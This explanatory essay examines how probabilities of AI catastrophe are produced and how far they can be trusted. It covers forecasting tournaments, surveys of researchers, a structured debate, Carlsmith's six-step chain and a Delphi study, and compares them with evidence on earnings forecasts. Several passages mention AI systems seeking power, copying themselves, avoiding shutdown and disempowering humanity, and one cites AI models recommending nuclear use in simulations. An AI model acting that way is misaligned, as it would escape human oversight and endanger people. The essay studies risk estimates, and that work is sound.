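Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they studied, since a greater danger makes their work look more important. The nuclear experts did overestimate the danger in their 25-year forecasts, but by less than the other forecasters did. Border experts underestimated how much borders would change. So we can't safely assume that experts overestimate a risk just because they have built careers on it.

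These results are limited because the nuclear experts' success depends heavily on three countries and the 25 years after 1997 were fairly calm. Many of the questions were also easy, since an attentive newspaper reader could have ruled out Sweden or Brazil. But the experts still did better when Tetlock and colleagues counted only India, Pakistan and North Korea as hard cases, so easy questions don't explain all of their lead.

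The scale is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in rare catastrophes. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%, and Tetlock had told them to answer zero if they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. On that scale, 3% and 0.38% chances of extinction from AI would both have become zero, so the study can't show whether anyone can tell such small probabilities apart 25 years ahead.

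### How risk adds up over time

An event that is unlikely in any one year can be likely over a century. If it has a probability f in each period, the chance that it doesn't happen in any of T periods is (1 − f)ᵀ. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. The chance of a century without nuclear war is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one is 63.4%. Simply adding the yearly probabilities instead would give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%.

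The formula also works in reverse: a 10% chance of AI catastrophe between now and 2100 is equivalent to a chance of about 0.14% every year. Because AI systems keep changing, the real risk is unlikely to stay level for that long, so 0.14% is not a forecast for any particular year.

The formula assumes that f is known and constant, and that what happens in one period doesn't affect the next. If f is uncertain and you put in your best guess, the answer is too high. For example, if you think the yearly chance of nuclear war is equally likely to be 2% or zero, your best guess is 1%, and the formula gives a 63% chance of war within a century. Your probability should be about 43%, which is the average of 87% (the chance of war within a century if the yearly chance is 2%) and zero.

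Tetlock's forecasters gave higher probabilities for longer periods, but often not as high as a constant risk would imply. If the risk is constant, a person who gives an event a 20% chance over five years should give it 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most people who started at 10% or more gave lower probabilities for the longer periods than a constant risk would imply. The nuclear experts came closest to the constant-risk figures. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people stick too closely to their first number. Some forecasters may also have been unsure how high the risk was, in which case lower figures would have been reasonable.

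The 1997 group also gave probabilities that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts' average was 5% for the next ten years and 40% for the next century, which matches the formula for a constant risk. The other forecasters' averages were 13% and 42%, but a constant 13% per decade would compound to 75% over a century. This is only a rough check, because disagreement within a group has the same effect as one person's uncertainty about f.

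The two groups disagreed about the next decade but gave almost the same answer for the century. Forecasts for the century differed according to people's general view of nuclear deterrence. Those who thought it fragile gave much higher probabilities than those who thought it robust, and the correlation had an absolute value of 0.77.

No one used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the nuclear experts, who had given lower probabilities of nuclear use, got better scores. A single nuclear war would have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the yearly risk in those years was 5% and the world was lucky, or whether it was a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war would have been 28%.

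### Forecasts of AI and climate technology

The 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction from AI came from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters took part. The tournament also included questions with much earlier deadlines, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which summarises how the participants did.

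Participants badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities, in percent, that they had assigned to results AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1 | 43.5 |
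| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

Four such surprises are more damaging than one, which would prove little. But they weren't independent, because all four depended on the rapid improvement of large language models.

The same people made the opposite mistake with climate technology, expecting too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured about 0.01 million.

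In these examples, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

However, the average individual in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Chan and colleagues found something similar in finance, where dividend yields could have predicted most of the difference in growth that analysts identified.

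The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change will also be right about catastrophes until the first one happens, so its success is no reason to think the risk of an AI catastrophe is zero.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. The improvement over individuals fits Tetlock's older data, in which averaging helped most with 25-year forecasts.

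So far, short-range accuracy in the tournament has not shown whose long-range estimates to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. Participants who did well on the 38 questions gave neither consistently higher nor consistently lower probabilities of catastrophe by 2100 than those who did badly, and the correlations were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, luck in the accuracy scores could hide a weak relationship, but there is no sign of a strong one.

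The participants' mistakes about AI progress don't establish whether their catastrophe forecasts were accurate, either. Someone who underestimated how fast AI would improve might also have underestimated the danger, but the probability of catastrophe also depends on whether capable systems turn out to be dangerous and whether people can control them. A mathematics score is weak evidence on those questions.

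More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### AI forecasters and the difference between months and decades

In 2026, AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people.

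A forecaster who always said 50% would score 50 on this scale, and one who was certain and right every time would score 100. Harford points out that even the best forecasters are closer to guesswork than to perfection. The comparison between superforecasters and AI systems is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have been answering newer ones, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty.

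Metaculus, a forecasting website, makes a more direct comparison by giving its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 but only −1.25 on 99 shared questions in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for the following season, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still did better than any single bot.

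These questions covered very short periods. Typical ones in the spring were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before mid-March. All of them had answers by the end of May.

Good short-range forecasters rely on habits that may not work over decades. Metaculus instructs its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sensible for a question about next month, but in Tetlock's nuclear forecasts, the error from always predicting no change was six times as large at 25 years as at five. An AI catastrophe would be an extreme departure from the status quo, so a forecaster who favors the status quo could forecast accurately for years and still badly underestimate the probability of catastrophe.

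The superforecasters' own record is also mostly short-range. In the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that made them famous, most questions had horizons of one to six months. Open Philanthropy found that superforecasters were about as likely to be on the right side of 50% a year before a question closed as they were four months before, while ordinary forecasters did little better than chance a year ahead. This suggests that superforecasters have real skill at horizons of at least a year, but applying that result to forecasts for 2100 would be a bold extrapolation.

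Forecasters have also kept underestimating progress in AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from the summer of 2026, when leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Some experts doubt that the forecasters have a systematic problem, but this miss was in the same direction as the tournament's misses on AI, even though the forecasts looked only months ahead.

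Forecasts of AI catastrophe are often conditional, such as an estimate of the probability of disaster if somebody builds a system more capable than any human. In tests about a year before Alexander wrote, AI systems did significantly worse at forecasting conditional questions than ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

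Running the same kind of tournament with longer deadlines would mean waiting decades for each round of feedback. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk for this reason, and because it is hard to find short-range questions that can stand in for the long-range ones. Testing an AI system on the questions from 1997 wouldn't help much, since its training data would probably reveal which countries went on to test nuclear weapons.

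Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are trying another method, using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can replay a game from the same saved position many times, which is impossible with the real world, and count how often an event happens. This lets them check whether a forecaster's estimate of 10% was right. Someone would still have to show that a forecaster who does well in a game with fixed rules can also judge the risk from a technology that nobody has built yet.

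## How AI catastrophe probabilities are produced

Every published probability of AI catastrophe is based on someone's judgment. Researchers have gathered these judgments through surveys, a forecasting tournament, a structured debate, expert panels and step-by-step arguments. The results range from about 0.1% to more than 50%. Some of this variation is real disagreement, but much of it comes from differences in what counts as a catastrophe, what period the forecast covers and who answered.

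### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report one of the largest surveys of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they emailed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and offered $50 for a reply. They got 2,778 responses, from about 15% of the working addresses.

A random group of 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no deadline. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was about three times as high, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, went back to the individual answers and found that the middle 90% of them ran from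 0% to 70%.

The question behind the 5% figure covered both extinction and disempowerment, though people often quote the figure as a probability of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing for good any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. That could happen while people stay alive and even well off. Someone who answered 5% might have thought extinction very unlikely and disempowerment fairly plausible, but readers couldn't tell that from the answer.

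Grace and colleagues gave two other random groups slightly different questions about the same outcome.

| Wording | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely from loss of control than from AI advances overall. Yet the median for loss of control was twice the median for AI advances overall. By a rough calculation, the gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The 2022 survey had the same two medians. Perhaps a specific story makes the outcome easier to imagine, much as stock analysts find it easy to picture the next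 Google.

The 100-year deadline made little difference. Either the researchers expected nearly all of the risk to fall within a century, or they didn't pay much attention to the deadline.

Nearly all the respondents also answered a question in a different format. They assumed that somebody will build machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 9%. Assuming that such machines will exist should, if anything, raise the probability of disaster, but 9% is well below the mean answer to each of the three direct questions. People who would otherwise have typed 50% or 80% may have given lower numbers because they had to leave room for good outcomes.

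Answers about timing depended even more on how the question was asked. Some researchers named the year by which such machines would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Grace and colleagues accept that effects this large make even the averages an unreliable guide to the truth.

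The respondents are experts in AI research, but not necessarily in forecasting or AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Researchers in the 2023 survey who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities. That could mean the arguments are convincing, or that people who are already worried spend more time thinking about them.

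### The same question in a lecture hall

In March 2026, people at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answered nearly the same question before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys, out of about 180 who attended.

Before the talk, the median answer was already in the 40–60% range, around ten times the AI researchers' median. The most obvious explanation is that people who go to an evening lecture on a book with that title are not typical. Knowledge of the subject doesn't explain the gap, since people who knew a lot and people who knew little gave similar answers beforehand.

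The question had also changed in two ways. Attendees had to assume that AI companies would continue largely without outside interference, which rules out some ways a catastrophe might be averted. They also had to choose from seven ranges, only two of which were below 20%. Someone who thought the probability was 0.01% had to choose the same range as someone who thought it was 4%.

After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median had moved up to the 60–80% range. The apparent 20-point jump is partly an effect of the wide ranges. Of the 89 people, 54 kept the same answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Using the midpoint of each range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

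Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their probability afterwards, and none lowered it. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it. The discussion included counterarguments, but people who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll.

Kestin and Soares don't present their audience as representative, and 50% is not a sound estimate of the risk. Their survey is useful because its question is so close to the one the AI researchers answered, which shows that the result can be 5% or 50% depending on who responds.

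### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament was an attempt to get more careful answers than a survey, where a respondent might spend a few seconds on a question. According to Hadshar, who summarised it with the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read the reasoning of other teams.

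The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and who accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. They hoped the second skill, called "intersubjective accuracy", might be an early sign of who is good at long-range forecasting.

The tournament had separate forecasts for catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of the people alive would die within a five-year period, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people would be left. These are the median probabilities for each outcome by 2100.

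| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

In the two AI rows, the experts are AI specialists. The figures are easy to mix up, and quoting the wrong one can make the risk from AI look higher or lower than the forecasters judged it. The 20% in the tournament's results is the probability of a catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. The 0.38% is for human extinction from AI, and the same group gave an AI catastrophe, with perhaps a billion deaths, more than five times that probability.

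Months of discussion and cash bonuses did not lead the groups to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another wanted to call people and examine their assumptions, but had only comment threads.

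The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that has long treated extinction from AI as a serious possibility. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19% of superforecasters. If those who stayed were the ones who cared most about extinction, their median estimate could be higher than that of AI specialists in general.

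A person's general outlook seems to affect the probabilities they give. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI catastrophe also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Those who were better at predicting other people's opinions (intersubjective accuracy) gave lower probabilities for every kind of catastrophe. This would favour the superforecasters if people with this skill were also better at predicting events, but nobody has shown that they are over such long periods. Results on the tournament's short-range questions haven't settled whose long-range forecasts to trust either.

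The most worrying result, described by Grace and colleagues, is that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI in a separate survey differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people gave odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. People may think of percentages as numbers between 1 and 99, and associate odds with rare events such as winning the lottery or being struck by lightning.

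An employee of the institute, replying to comments, thought the tournament's participants would be less prone to this effect, since superforecasters are used to small probabilities and most of the experts already had opinions. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still be a factor of almost a thousand. The organisers had not tested for it among the participants.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress

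The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The panel answered one question for two futures, using the tournament's threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years. In the slow future, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

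| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians. Splitting the question helps to separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous it will be. Each column is conditional on a particular future, so to get an overall forecast you also have to decide how likely each future is. If you gave the rapid one a 30% chance and treated everything else as slow, you would get 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4% by 2100. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so the 30% would be at least as unreliable as the other numbers.

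The same panel's estimates also depended heavily on the threshold for a disaster. The experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the superforecasters gave 70%. Superforecasters have a reputation for being relaxed about AI, but they were more pessimistic than the experts about this smaller kind of disaster. Forecasters expected it to come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks.

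### The structured debate

One possible explanation for why disagreement persisted in the tournament is that participants hadn't engaged with each other enough. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by putting 22 people who strongly disagreed into a longer and more intensive discussion. The estimates of 0.001 and 0.25 that Lohn cites come from this study. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises it, and Rosenberg and colleagues published a version in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

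The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had 11 experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

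They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", defined as at least a million years with fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI takes over but keeps billions of people comfortable wouldn't count. One reader of the summary, who otherwise shared the concerned group's views, thought extinction was about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

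The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Whether this counts as convergence depends on the scale. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8% in log-odds, which better reflect differences between small probabilities. Much of the movement was also unrelated to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

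Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of understanding doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

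These differences arose because the two groups used different reference classes. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both starting points are reasonable, but they lead to very different base rates. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

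That last difference should make evidence useful, and one of the best questions the groups found was about such evidence. The question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

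An example from the summary helps explain why. Suppose a concerned participant puts the probability at 25% and picks a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and the other would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%), as it must be if the person's beliefs are consistent. A sceptic who puts the probability at 1% might pick a different question, with a 20% chance of an alarming answer that would raise the estimate to 3.37%. Even if each got the answer that moved them most towards the other, the sceptic's estimate would still be lower.

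The groups were much closer on a broader question. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI will cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years. Both the outcome and the time horizon differed from the earlier question, so it's hard to say how much each narrowed the gap. The 30% figure suggests that "sceptic" is a misleading label, since it implies a substantial long-term risk from AI.

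The two medians summarize the opinions of two small groups that the institute chose because they disagreed with each other. They are sometimes treated as the lower and upper ends of expert opinion, but the gap between them would have been smaller if the institute had recruited milder sceptics.

### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a different approach in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He broke one route to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps had happened. The last column shows the product of the probabilities up to and including each step.

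| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI systems that plan and understand the wider world | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
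| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The main advantage of a chain is that a critic can see where the number comes from. Someone who accepts every step except the third, which they would put at 10%, can calculate their own answer of about 1.3%. A critic can't adjust the 5% from the researcher survey in this way.

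In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes about 75%, is enough to double the product, and small errors in the probabilities compound in the same way.

The probability given to each step is also still a judgment, and some steps are nearly as hard to estimate as the final answer. There is no record of past cases in which AI systems seized some power, so there is no base rate for how often they would go on to disempower everyone. Breaking the problem into steps shows the reasoning but doesn't supply the missing base rates.

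Carlsmith's chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, so his figure isn't an estimate of the total risk from AI, even if every step is right. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss several other routes, including deliberate misuse, careless organisations, competitive pressure and a gradual handover of decisions with no single disaster. Each would need its own chain, and the routes overlap, so adding up the results would count some catastrophes twice. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability of extinction.

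### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Some of the highest recent figures come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

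The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. For each one they felt qualified to judge, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the mean probability they gave to a catastrophic result was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest means were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical safety measures, both estimates fell to about 12%.

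"Catastrophic" meant something much milder here than in the tournament, so these numbers are less alarming than they sound. A risk qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The tournament's threshold was about 800 times as many deaths. A loss of $100 billion is less than 1% of what the American economy produces in a year. The estimates also cover harms that few people have in mind when they talk about AI wiping out humanity. Even with safety measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophic environmental harm at 12% and of catastrophic inequality and unemployment at 11%.

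After a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the scale's financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI risks may already cost more than $10 billion a year. But they left the ceiling of the level below at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss didn't fit anywhere. They also acknowledge that the different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, since a permanent dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

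Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the overall probability that something catastrophic will happen by 2030, and they warn readers not to infer it from the 24 figures. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But many of the risks overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. If the risks overlapped completely, the overall probability could be as low as the highest single figure, 21.5%.

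Selection affects these figures too, because some experts volunteered and all of them rated only the risks they specialised in, which are probably the ones they worry about most. As a result, between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The published figures are also means, which a few high answers can pull far above the median, as the researcher survey shows.

### Which estimates can be compared

The tournament and the institute's 2026 panel are the most comparable, since experts in both estimated the probability of AI killing more than 10% of people by 2100. The tournament's AI experts gave 12%. The panel's experts gave 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, so their overall estimate should be below 12% however likely they think each scenario is. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups were made up of different people and the tournament's experts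 had unusually strong links to effective altruism.

The debate's question is also fairly close to the tournament's extinction question, because a collapse lasting a million years is nearly as extreme as extinction. The debate's concerned group finished at 20%, while the tournament's AI experts gave 3%. Most of that difference probably comes from how the institute recruited the concerned group.

Other figures look comparable but aren't. The researcher survey and Carlsmith's original report both give 5%, but the survey's figure is for extinction or disempowerment by any route, with no deadline, while Carlsmith's is for one route by 2070. Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's forecasters estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

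Differences in end date are the easiest to adjust for. If the annual risk were constant from 2021 onwards, Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 would become about 8% by 2100. No similar formula converts the probability of a million deaths into the probability of the end of humanity.

| Source | Outcome | Date range | Respondents | Probability | Can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No deadline | 1,321 AI researchers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Harvard audience, loosely |
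| Kestin and Soares | The same, if AI development is largely unimpeded | No deadline | 89 people at a talk | Median 40–60% before, 60–80% after | Researcher survey, loosely |
| Forecasting Research Institute, tournament | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Superforecasters; AI experts | Medians 2.1%; 12% | 2026 panel |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | AI experts | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Tournament's catastrophe figures |
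| Forecasting Research Institute, tournament | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | Superforecasters; AI experts | Medians 0.38%; 3% | Structured debate, roughly |
| Forecasting Research Institute, debate | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 11 sceptics; 11 concerned participants | Final medians 0.12%; 20% | Tournament's extinction figures, roughly |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | One philosopher | 5%, later more than 10% | None of the others directly |
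| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, for each risk | By 2030 | 34 to 163 experts per risk | Highest mean 21.5% | Other risks in the same study |

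## What the earnings evidence implies for a one-off catastrophe

For every ten points by which analysts expected the top group of companies to outgrow the bottom one, the actual gap over five years was less than five. AI forecasters seem to share some of the analysts' weaknesses, but that alone doesn't justify cutting a 25% estimate of AI catastrophe by half or more. The size of the correction, and even whether it lowers the estimate, depends on what number the estimate should move towards.

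### Weaknesses that AI forecasters probably share

Noise is the weakness of long-range earnings forecasts most likely to carry over to forecasts of a one-off catastrophe. To explain why noise grows with the horizon, De Silva and Thesmar model each forecast as a blend of what the evidence supports and a default, a rough number that the forecaster starts from. When the evidence is poor, forecasters rely more on their defaults, which are noisy. The model also correctly predicts that analysts disagree more about the distant future, and that their forecasts are noisier for companies with volatile earnings.

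People forecasting to 2100 have much less evidence than an analyst has about a company, so their defaults probably account for most of their answers. That would help explain why eight weeks of structured debate barely moved either the sceptics or the concerned group. However, de Silva and Thesmar measured noise in forecasts only one to three years ahead, so we can't infer from their results how much noise to expect over seven decades.

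Banerjee and colleagues found that analysts overreacted and disagreed more when results were slow to arrive or the information was qualitative and hard to verify. Most of the evidence about AI catastrophe is verbal argument, and the results may take decades to arrive.

It is less clear that AI forecasters overreact to recent news. AI researchers' median estimate was 5% in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between, and few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds about anything. Even if estimates had jumped, nobody could tell whether the jump was too large. Bordalo and colleagues could call analysts' revisions excessive because they saw how much of each earnings surprise lasted.

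Forecasters may also exaggerate to stand out. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* shows mathematically that someone who wants to beat a rival, rather than just score well, should usually report a probability closer to 0% or 100% than the one they believe. This could affect both sceptics who want a reputation for hard-headedness and worried people who want one for foresight.

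Herding has the opposite effect. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a prominent thinker who puts a rough estimate of 5% in a report. Readers adjust their own estimates towards it, and 5% soon becomes the moderate position. If the thinker had written 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead. So agreement among people who read each other's estimates is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

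AI forecasters probably also make too little allowance for their own ignorance. The finance chiefs' 80% ranges were about a third as wide as past returns justified, and they could have fixed this by widening them. But someone who gives a single probability for a yes-or-no event has no range to widen. They can only raise or lower the number, and it isn't obvious which they should do.

titotal's example is a man called Ed, whom a friend asks for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. Scientists' best estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer 700 times too high. He was right to allow for his ignorance, but he moved towards 50% when he should have moved towards how often such volcanoes erupt.

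### What analysts have and AI forecasters don't

Ed could have looked up the frequency of eruptions, and an analyst can look up how fast companies usually grow. There is no such average for AI catastrophe. A catastrophe of this kind has never happened, but the AI systems people are worried about haven't been built yet either.

Chan and colleagues could also follow more than a thousand companies from each starting year. Researchers can run repeated tests on AI systems, but only on parts of the problem. Lohn cites a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Anyone can check that figure by rerunning the simulations, but that wouldn't show how far a real president would defer to an AI system. Lohn thinks such studies help replace ignorance with measurable randomness, but that most of this work remains to be done.

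Analysts get feedback on a five-year forecast within five years, although the finance chiefs' experience suggests that people can fail to learn from even yearly feedback. AI forecasters get feedback on milestones such as mathematics scores, but so far their accuracy on these milestones has been unrelated to whether they give a high or low probability of catastrophe.

Finally, correcting next year's growth forecasts with a slope from the 1980s and 1990s makes sense only if companies and analysts still behave much as they did then. That is a fair assumption for listed companies but not for AI, because the technology and people's response to it keep changing. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compared AI risk with asteroid risk. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes, then separately consider whether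 people could deflect the asteroid. AI has no equivalent baseline, because a company that makes its product more controllable for commercial reasons may also be reducing the risk.

Two people could agree on every technical question and still put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2% and 20%, because one expects governments and companies to respond well to warnings and the other doesn't. Analysts' earnings forecasts rarely have this problem, since a gloomy forecast doesn't usually cause a company to grow faster.

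### Shrinking a probability of catastrophe

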